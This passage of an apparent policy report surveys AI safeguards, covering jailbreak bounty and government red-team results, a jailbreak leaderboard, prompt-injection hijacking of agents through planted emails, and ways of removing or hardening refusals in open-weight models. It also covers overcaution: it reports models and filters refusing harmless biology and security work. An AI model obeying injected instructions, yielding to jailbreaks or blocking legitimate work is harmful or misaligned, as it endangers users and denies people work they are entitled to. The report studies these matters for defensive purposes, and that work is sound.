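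The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and about a twenty-ninth as much as the older pair. If the older pair still added 23% to the compute needed to run the model, the final system would add less than 1%.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on live traffic and measured a refusal rate of 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own later implementation of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, so the reduction is smaller than their comparison implies. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

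The vulnerability rates fell by nearly three-quarters from the first system to the last, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have revealed 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants sample questions and grading criteria, and increasing the rewards for strategies that worked on every question. The systems also protected different Claude models. The results suggest that the final system is harder to break, but they don't establish by how much.

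The most serious failures, in which one strategy got the model to answer all eight questions, also became rarer. Participants found four against the first system, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own estimates, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the cascade, and none against the final system in more than 1,700 hours of attempts. But according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, meaning ones that work on most of the harmful requests in some area. Better-equipped attackers may therefore achieve more than the large group of paid participants in the bounty programme did.

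Even successful attackers may not get the model's full ability. Cunningham and colleagues examined two jailbreaks under which Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. They also found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could let harmful requests through, and that improving the classifiers would not fix these bugs.

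Government testing has been less reassuring than the bounty programme. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. However, the work required had risen sharply. For two leading models released six months apart, the time needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The testers could use a publicly known weakness against the first model but had to develop a new attack for the second.

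Protection was much weaker outside biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. It thinks the strength of the safeguards depends mainly on how much effort the company has put into them.

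In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it could still get past the safeguards on the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that by May the institute's red team had obtained hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Fine-tuning a model through a hosted service can also weaken its refusals, and the institute warns that the resulting vulnerabilities may be hard to mitigate.

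In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four hosted models under identical conditions. It ran 1,500 attacks against each, all built from publicly documented techniques, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

| Hosted model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
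|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Unlocking the cheapest area on Grok 4.5 cost $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. FAR.AI describes the test as a minimum standard, so the two zeros don't contradict the British results, which came from experts who could invent new attacks. An attacker refused by one service can also go to another. Running a model on a server lets a company protect it well, but these companies did so to very different degrees.

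### Rare harms and false alarms

A system that refuses 0.05% of traffic refuses 500 exchanges in every million. How many of those 500 are mistakes depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose the system catches 90% of them. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a million exchanges include 10 harmful ones. The system catches nine, so the other 491 refusals are false. In general,

share of refusals that are false = 1 − (share of harmful exchanges caught × share of all exchanges that are harmful) ÷ refusal rate

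| Harmful exchanges | Number per million | Correct refusals | False refusals | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 491 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 410 | 82% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 200 | 180 | 320 | 64% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

In the first row, catching the tenth harmful exchange would hardly change the share of refusals that are false. The provider can lower that share substantially only by flagging fewer harmless exchanges. For the same reason, the first stage of a cascade shouldn't refuse anything by itself. Anthropic's probe passes about 55,000 exchanges per million to the next stage, and if only 10 in a million are harmful, at least 99.98% of those 55,000 are harmless.

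Whether such a high share of false flags is acceptable depends on what the provider does with them. Refusing 491 harmless exchanges in a million may be reasonable if it also stops nine requests for weapons. Closing an account after a single flag would be much harder to justify, because 98 out of 100 closures would be mistakes. Waiting for a second flag may not protect someone who studies viruses, because that person asks about viruses all day and may set off many false alarms. The chance that two harmless requests in a row would both be flagged is one in 4 million only if false flags occur at random.

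This also means an average can hide a high rate of false flags for one group. If biologists sent 1% of requests and received all the false flags, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that about 5% of their requests were wrongly flagged.

### False refusals in biology

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to the first. Counting only refusals of harmful requests would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without classifiers, so its scores reflect differences in how the models are accessed as well as in the models themselves.

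*RefusalBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to biology research. Its prompts concern either ordinary targets for human medicines or proteins linked to disease-causing organisms. One of its measures is Youden's J, here the share of riskier requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses 90% of the first group and 10% of the second scores 0.8, while one that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at spotting requests with potentially dangerous uses, which suggests its extra caution was directed at harmless requests.

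The company behind a model predicted refusals better than the model's country of origin. *RefusalBench* found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's API, so if other services refused 5% of a set of prompts, Anthropic's would refuse about 53%. The estimate is imprecise because the test included so few models, and accounting for this gives a range of about 6 to 78 times. Nearly all of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same reason code, so *RefusalBench* attributes the effect to Anthropic's service rather than the models' weights. If that is right, running the same weights without the service would eliminate many of these refusals.

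*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it carry out tasks. They refused a significant share of routine biology work but failed to recognise many hidden threats. The benchmark's creators think that refusals depend more on a request's wording than on its biology, so the name of a disease can be enough to block harmless work. They say in LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* that the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine requests more often than disguised dangerous ones, and that downloadable classifiers also did poorly on these tasks. They could not tell which safeguard had caused a refusal on the hosted services, because an outside tester sees only that the API has blocked the request.

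A provider can choose to accept many false refusals, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. The company says it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It thought misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic, and blocking the subject let it release the model for everything else. In its June 2026 launch announcement, Anthropic said the model's safeguards, which also covered areas such as cybersecurity, were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

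Anthropic's own products sent blocked questions to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. API customers got no answer unless they had set up a retry with that model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis ran its general index of ability, about 8% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8. At launch, a clinic employee who asked Fable 5 about two drugs would probably also have received an answer from Opus 4.8.

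In August, Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filter. It spent several weeks rewriting the rules with help from experts, then retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful content. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that, in testing, this cut biology questions sent to another model by about 85%. That figure counts all redirected questions, so it doesn't show what share of the remaining ones are harmless. Fable 5 can now answer everyday health questions and interpret laboratory results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a different model, so Fable 5 can't be used for some drug development.

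The following month Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, because the model had become more capable at it. The company accepted that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless work, a problem Hugging Face had encountered while investigating the attack on its servers. Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

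## Experiments on safeguards for downloadable models

Without a provider's classifiers and account checks, a downloaded model's behaviour depends on its training and on whatever safeguards its operator adds.

### Models as released

In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, which compares self-run and hosted models. Testers ran three Chinese open-weight models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6) without adding filters, to match what users get when they run the models themselves. They reached models from Anthropic and OpenAI through cloud APIs, with the same safeguards the public gets. The results show what each kind of user would encounter, but not which company trains better refusals, because only the hosted models had added safeguards.

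GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June. CAISI sent it 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. It refused most of them, even when CAISI added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI also gave it 10 tasks in which a model has up to 300 messages to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and it refused none of them. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request doesn't sound malicious.

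That may explain why the nonprofit SaferAI got a worse result from the same model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Hugging Face found that such refusals also obstruct people who defend networks.

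In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models, and in more detail, but fewer than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. The testers scored only willingness and detail, so some of the detailed answers may have been wrong.

DeepSeek's models have done badly in such tests for longer. According to the law and policy site Just Security, one of them complied with every CAISI request for help with hacking and online scams. These comparisons come from a government with a stake in the result. When NIST, which houses CAISI, announced an earlier DeepSeek evaluation, the US Commerce Secretary used it to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A model with weak refusals also isn't necessarily among the most capable. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

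The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July, days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in 10, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. So Kimi K3 was limited by its ability rather than its refusals. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their capabilities, so the scores don't show which models would have refused. The simulated network also had no defenders, so real networks would be harder to attack.

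Z.ai took more visible precautions with its next model, GLM-5.3. It delayed the August release by two weeks for extra safety testing, according to Baptista and Chen's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* in The Straits Times. The company said it had also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is built into the weights that users download.

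The training seems to have done little to stop people who wanted to get past it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and chose the tests. But the security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, and The Straits Times reports that the model refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. It completed three of the firm's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own systems, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge.

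In one kind of attack, the person running the model wants its safeguards to work. If the clinic lets a downloaded model act as an agent, using tools such as email to carry out tasks, a stranger might send an email with hidden instructions to forward patient files. CAISI tried 31 public attacks of this type, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept searching for better attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. These results matter more to the clinic than the refusal scores, because the stranger can't change the weights of the clinic's copy.

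### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All these tests left the models' own refusals in place, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards quickly and cheaply. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of text models that people have already fine-tuned to remove safeguards. A safeguard that can withstand this has to change the knowledge in the model or how easily the model can learn.

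O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the first approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed material related to biological weapons from a body of text, trained language models from scratch on the rest, and then tried to teach the models the removed material.

The filter worked in two stages. The researchers had a language model draw up a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics, and a simple program searched the training text for those words. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to be flagged and went straight into the training set. The rest went to a small classifier trained on about 198,000 examples to tell the unwanted material from ordinary biology and other text. Running the classifier on only these documents saved computing power, as in Anthropic's cascade. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computing power as training the model, and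 the full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips.

The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for the main part of pretraining they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keywords had flagged, 8.42% of the total. They compared two filters in a shorter final stage, which used more instructive and specialised text. Keywords alone removed 9.36% of the documents in that stage. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, because it labelled nearly half of the flagged documents harmless.

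Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, whether or not its training text was filtered. To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues used an existing multiple-choice test about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects showed no apparent decline.

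The researchers then tried to undo their own safeguard by further training the filtered models on 305 million tokens about the removed topics, in about 10,000 steps (updates to the weights). The safeguard lasted more than ten times as long as the best ones that developers apply after pretraining.

In absolute terms this isn't much resistance. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of each model's original training text, and the attack took around 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They think the scarcity of suitable text may be a bigger obstacle. The dataset they used is only a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, and its creators reported spending more than $200,000 on it and its accompanying tests.

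The filtered models also didn't regain the missing knowledge when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless text, in this case encyclopaedia articles. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident.

Filtering fails when the prompt contains the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues took summaries of 1,000 biology papers and had another model write a question about each that experts could answer from memory but non-experts could answer only with the summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summaries. A user who has the right papers, or connects the model to a search tool that can find them, can therefore supply much of what the filter removed. That user could also read the papers directly, so the model may add little in these cases.

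A provider could even use this weakness by hosting a filtered model and connecting it to a database of sensitive research only for users it has vetted. Users who download a model decide for themselves what to connect it to.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the training text, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to teach than an ignorant one. This didn't work, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making the models familiar enough with biological ideas to exploit clues in the test.

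### Why filtering did less for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data of gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that researchers found the filtering ineffective. They suspect that success depends on details of how developers build the filter. Outsiders can't easily check this, because developers often don't publish how much text they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it.

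Another possible explanation is how OpenAI tested the model. When its researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology, they let it browse the web, which could have supplied facts the filter had kept out. The gpt-oss models are also larger than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which tend to learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. If they do, a few missed documents might be enough to teach them what the filter was supposed to remove.

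How well filtering training data works also depends on the topic. Existing studies suggest that removing an entire field of science or engineering gives lasting protection, while removing a narrow scientific topic doesn't. Filtering out toxic language hasn't worked well either, and some models trained this way were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in only a small share of documents. By their account, a model doesn't need any particular fact to be abusive or to go along with a criminal request, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

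It is unclear how well filtering would work for hacking, the open-weight ability that has worried governments most in 2026. Attacking a computer system takes much of the same knowledge as defending it, an overlap that Casper and colleagues list as an open problem. A filter that removed both kinds of knowledge would make the model less useful to people who secure software.

### Training a model to resist change

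Data filtering comes too late for a model that is already trained, but the developer can still try unlearning or tamper-resistant training. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. Tamper-resistant training aims to make harmful abilities hard to bring back.

Call the model's weights θ, and let A(θ) be the weights after somebody has trained the model further with harmful intent. Ordinary safety training makes the model with weights θ behave well. Tamper-resistant training also tries to make A(θ) behave well. One way to write the aim is to choose the θ that minimises

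loss on useful tasks(θ) + λ × average harm(A(θ))

The average runs over a set of simulated attacks, and λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance. The second term makes this difficult because, to calculate it, the training program has to attack the model repeatedly while the model is still learning. The result also covers only the attacks that the developer thought to simulate, and an attacker can choose a different one. O'Brien and colleagues left a well-known method of this type out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate. Earlier tests had also found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

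They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Let h be the model's activations at some layer when it reads a passage, and h′ the activations for the same passage after the new training. How closely the two point in the same direction is

similarity = (h · h′) ÷ (|h| × |h′|)

where |h| is the length of h. If h is (3, 4), then an h′ of (6, 8) has a similarity of 1, because it points the same way. An h′ of (4, −3) is at right angles to h and has a similarity of 0. For dangerous passages, circuit breaking pushes the similarity towards 0, so that later layers no longer receive the information in a form they can use. For harmless passages, it keeps the activations close to what they were.

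The *Deep Ignorance* experiments found that circuit breaking and data filtering fail in different circumstances:

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Little dangerous knowledge | Little dangerous knowledge |
| Hostile prompts | Better against some | Better against others |
| Further training on harmless text | Holds | Soon fails |
| Further training on the removed topics | Resists far longer | Fails early |
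| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Further training with the answer also supplied | Fails | Fails |

Developers can use both at once. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to hostile prompts and stopped it from using answers in the prompt. But no combination withstood the attack in the last row.

The third row shows a flaw in circuit breaking, because training on encyclopaedia articles about other subjects restored the suppressed knowledge of biological weapons. Those articles don't teach a model about such weapons, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research describing fine-tuning as a thin wrapper that a little more training can remove, leaving the underlying abilities intact.

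Further training has quickly undone most safeguards added after pretraining. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred steps or fewer have consistently been enough. UK AISI puts the requirement at dozens of training examples and a few minutes. Successful unlearning is also hard to confirm. A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge may have lost that knowledge or only stopped showing it, and the two can look the same until someone trains the model further.

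### Testing for the worst case

Because refusals give so little protection once the weights are public, a developer deciding whether to publish them needs to know what the model could do without refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* compares the resulting model with closed models, including OpenAI's o3, and with other open-weight models.

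Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of risk in both fields. gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

This test is more relevant than counting refusals, but OpenAI was judging its own product against a threshold it had set itself. Such a test can also find only a lower bound on the worst case, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks, because someone else may train the model more effectively. OpenAI had to rely on what it could discover before August 2025, but the weights will stay available as training methods improve.

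Other developers had published less. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. They published software that lets developers run such tests, and defined a score for the result:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects × share of harmful requests answered

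The safety gap is how much this score rises when somebody removes the safeguards. Suppose a small model gets 40% of the knowledge questions right and a large one gets 80%. Both answer 10% of harmful requests with the safeguards and 90% without them. The small model's score rises from 0.04 to 0.36, a gap of 0.32, and the large model's rises from 0.08 to 0.72, a gap of 0.64. Both models refuse the same share of harmful requests, but the large one's gap is twice as big because it gets twice as many knowledge questions right.

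Dombrowski and colleagues measured this in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap widened as the models grew, so the larger an open-weight model is, the less reliably a refusal score from a test like CAISI's indicates what a malicious user could do with the model.

The individual scores are less reliable than the trend. The harmful requests and the knowledge questions are separate sets, so the formula assumes that a model's accuracy on the knowledge questions would carry over to the harmful requests. The knowledge questions include the biology test that rewards choosing the longest answer. A model with no knowledge of biology could score 0.46 by choosing the longest answer each time and answering every harmful request. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only a proxy, since publishing a benchmark of real weapons questions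 with expert answers could itself be dangerous.

UK AISI has ranked the available safeguards, and the two it considers among the most important both apply before release. One is curating the training data to make the model less dangerous. The other is a full-access audit, in which testers receive the weights and can modify the model to look for the worst it can do. The audit measures the remaining danger, which helps the developer decide whether to release the model. The ratings are the best guesses of researchers on the institute's safeguards team. The institute's high opinion of data filtering rests partly on its own work, since it took part in the *Deep Ignorance* research, though it also cites similar findings from Anthropic. It says that no current method can guarantee safety.

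### Filters for deployers who want them

Although users can disable a filter that comes with a model, UK AISI considers such filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as components that developers can build into products. The clinic and the shop want a filter, so how well it works matters most to them.

Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are safety classifiers that anyone can download. Llama Guard is a language model trained to label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe according to a list of hazards. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer writes a policy, and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it before giving a verdict. Deployers can therefore set different rules without retraining the model. A clinic, for example, would want its staff to be able to ask about fatal doses, which a homework app for children might block. The reasoning takes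 extra time and computing power, so a busy service may want to use gpt-oss-safeguard only as the second stage of a cascade.

Evidence on how well downloadable classifiers work is mixed at best. The ones LatchBio tested did poorly on disguised biology tasks. Dombrowski and colleagues, however, trusted Llama Guard enough to filter data with it. They had a language model write questions about weapons and hacking, then used Llama Guard to discard those it classified as safe, which left 1,111. This was a practical way to build a test for other models, but the test can't be used to find harmful questions that Llama Guard misses, because any question it wrongly classified as safe was discarded.

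A filter may also catch mostly what the model would have refused anyway. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests and a filter misses 20% of them. If the two make unrelated mistakes, only 2% of harmful requests get through. If the filter misses every harmful request that the model answers, 10% still get through, and the filter has added cost and false refusals without preventing any harmful answers. GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but accepted technical tasks that didn't sound malicious. A filter that looks for malicious wording would miss the same tasks. A deployer should test a filter on harmful requests that the model actually answers, since a score on harmful requests in general can make the combination look safer than it is.

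Apple builds its guardrails into the system software. When an app uses Apple's language model on an iPhone, the system checks both the prompt and the answer, and returns an error to the app if it blocks either one. This protects users even if the app's developer is careless, whereas a downloadable classifier works only if the developer remembers to add it. But the guardrails cover only Apple's model, so a developer whose app uses a different downloaded model has to add a separate filter.

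A firm that runs an open-weight model behind its own API has most of the controls a provider has, and can train a probe like Anthropic's. For example, if a hospital group runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers and its staff can reach the model only through a chat page, they can send prompts but can't alter the weights, rewrite the system prompt or switch off any filters.

This changes which experiments matter to the group. Its staff can attack the model only with prompts, and strangers can attack it only through the emails and documents it reads. CAISI's tests of jailbreaks and hijacking cover both kinds of attack. The ease of removing refusals concerns the group only if someone gets into the server. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, so its results are a baseline to which the group can add its own protection. CAISI warns that the same models might score differently when accessed through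 their developers' or cloud companies' APIs.

Unlike a large provider, the group still couldn't pay hundreds of thousands of dollars to find jailbreaks, and it would see attacks only on its own users. If its filter blocked an employee's request, the employee could run the same weights elsewhere.

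## Measurements of hallucination in hosted and downloadable models

The hospital group also needs to know whether its model's answers are true, which a filter that blocks weapons questions doesn't check. If closed-weight models made fewer false statements than open-weight ones, the group would have a reason to use a hosted service even if it could secure its own server perfectly. Researchers have tested for this difference in several ways since 2024, and their results depend heavily on what they count as false and whether the model may decline to answer.

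### Knowing and guessing

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures knowledge and guessing separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 short questions in law, health, software engineering and three other areas. The models can't search the web, and the prompt tells them that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If N is the number of questions, C the number of correct answers and W the number of incorrect ones, then

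accuracy = C ÷ N

hallucination rate = W ÷ (N − C)

net score = 100 × (C − W) ÷ N

The hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly, out of all those it answered wrongly, answered in part or declined to answer. It is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are false.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the November leaderboard of the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. These two figures imply the other one:

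wrong answers = 68 − 46 = 22% of all questions

hallucination rate = 22 ÷ (100 − 68) ≈ 69%

Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 65% to 73%. Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than any other model on the leaderboard, but when it can't answer correctly, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

The lowest hallucination rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+, from the Canadian company Cohere. Google has not released the weights of either Gemini model. Anyone can download Command A+, which Cohere released under a permissive open-source licence (Cohere, *Introducing Command A+*, 2026). Command A+ has a far lower hallucination rate than the closed model with the most knowledge.

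Command A+ achieves this by rarely answering. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) gave the model's accuracy at its launch in May as 9% and its net score as −4, so it got 13% of the questions wrong. The leaderboard gives Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54, which by the formulas implies an accuracy of (0.54 + 0.11) ÷ 1.11, or about 59%. The last column of this table leaves out partly correct answers, and Carbon's counts add up to 101 because of rounding.

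| Model | Weights | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Command A+ | Open | 9 | 13 | 78 | 14% | 59% |

When Command A+ answers one of these questions, it is wrong more often than right. Suppose each right answer earns the hospital group one point and each wrong one loses it k points. Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22k and Command A+ scores 9 − 13k, so Command A+ scores higher only if k is above about 6.6. At that penalty both models score far below zero, and the group would do better to use neither. This comparison is approximate because the Command A+ figures come from the older set of questions. Carbon stays above zero until k reaches about 12. Google at first offered Carbon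 only to organisations that defend against cyberattacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models in the 2025 results. Jackson and colleagues thought this hardly mattered in practice because every model they tested had attempted at least 42% of the questions. However, Command A+ seems to have attempted only about 22%, unless many of its answers were partly correct.

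The 2025 results also showed no clear split between open-weight and closed models. The open-weight Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer open-weight model with greater general ability. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model, got only 16% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26%, which made it more reliable than gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with similar accuracy. However, closed models hold the top places for accuracy. Developers don't seem to have tuned their models to the published questions, since the average score across 86 models was within 0.2 points of their average on the private questions.

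### Invented references

A model that supplies references without a search engine has to rely on memory. In a March 2026 audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser asked ten models for references in four academic fields and collected 69,557 citations. Software looked up each one in three databases and scored the best match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A citation that scored below 80 counted as hallucinated.

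This standard is strict. The software compares titles by dividing the number of words they share by the number of different words in the two together. If a model gets two words wrong in an eight-word title, the two titles share six of ten different words, which earns 36 points. Correct authors and a correct year bring the total to 76, so the citation counts as hallucinated even though a reader could probably find the paper. About 58% of the citations counted as hallucinated scored between 65 and 79. A model with web search checked 75 citations in that range and found that 71 were real. Only 6% of the hallucinated citations resembled nothing in the databases.

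Naser reports average rates of 41.3% for the five open-weight models and 42.3% for the five closed ones. These averages pool all the citations, so a model that cites more counts for more. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, both closed, gave the fewest citations and the most accurate ones. The published counts also allow other comparisons:

| Share of citations that count as hallucinated | Open-weight models | Closed-weight models |
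|---|---|---|
| Below 80 points, all citations pooled | 41.3% | 42.3% |
| Below 80 points, each model weighted equally | 41.5% | 37.1% |
| Lowest and highest model, below 80 points | 28.9% to 49.4% | 11.4% to 56.8% |
| Below 65 points, all citations pooled | 16.9% | 18.0% |
| Below 65 points, each model weighted equally | 17.1% | 17.2% |
| Lowest and highest model, below 65 points | 11.8% to 23.8% | 9.3% to 22.8% |

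Closed models look slightly worse, clearly better or no different, depending on the row. In every row, scores vary much more within each group than between the groups. Closed models had both the best strict score, from GPT-5-mini, and the worst, from Claude Haiku 4.5. The audit covered no flagship closed model such as Claude Opus, so it can't show how the best hosted models compare.

The academic field made more difference than whether a model's weights were downloadable. Under the strict standard, the rate was 26.6% for research on language and AI and 50.1% for structural engineering, which appears less often in freely available text. Every model also did worse when asked for recent works than for classic ones. Both results fit the theory that models make more errors about facts that appear rarely in their training data.

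### Invented software packages

Programmers install packages of ready-made code by typing their names. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register it and upload malicious code, which programmers who follow the model's advice may then install. In 2024 Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Of the packages that commercial models mentioned, 5.2% didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

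This is the clearest difference between open and closed models in any of these studies, but it may be out of date. Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, and checked the package names against the live registries in November. Hallucination rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, was at 4.8%.

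Some of the improvement comes from better checking, since Churilov no longer counts correct code as a hallucination when a package's internal name differs from its registered one. But in an earlier version of the paper, which checked names against fixed lists of packages from 2025, DeepSeek V3.2's rate was 5.9%, still far below 21.7%. The bigger weakness is that one model can't represent all open-weight models. Churilov left out small models and compressed local copies, and warns that models a tier below the frontier may still perform as they did in 2024. The DeepSeek result is also a little uncertain, because DeepSeek's API sometimes reported a different model version during the test.

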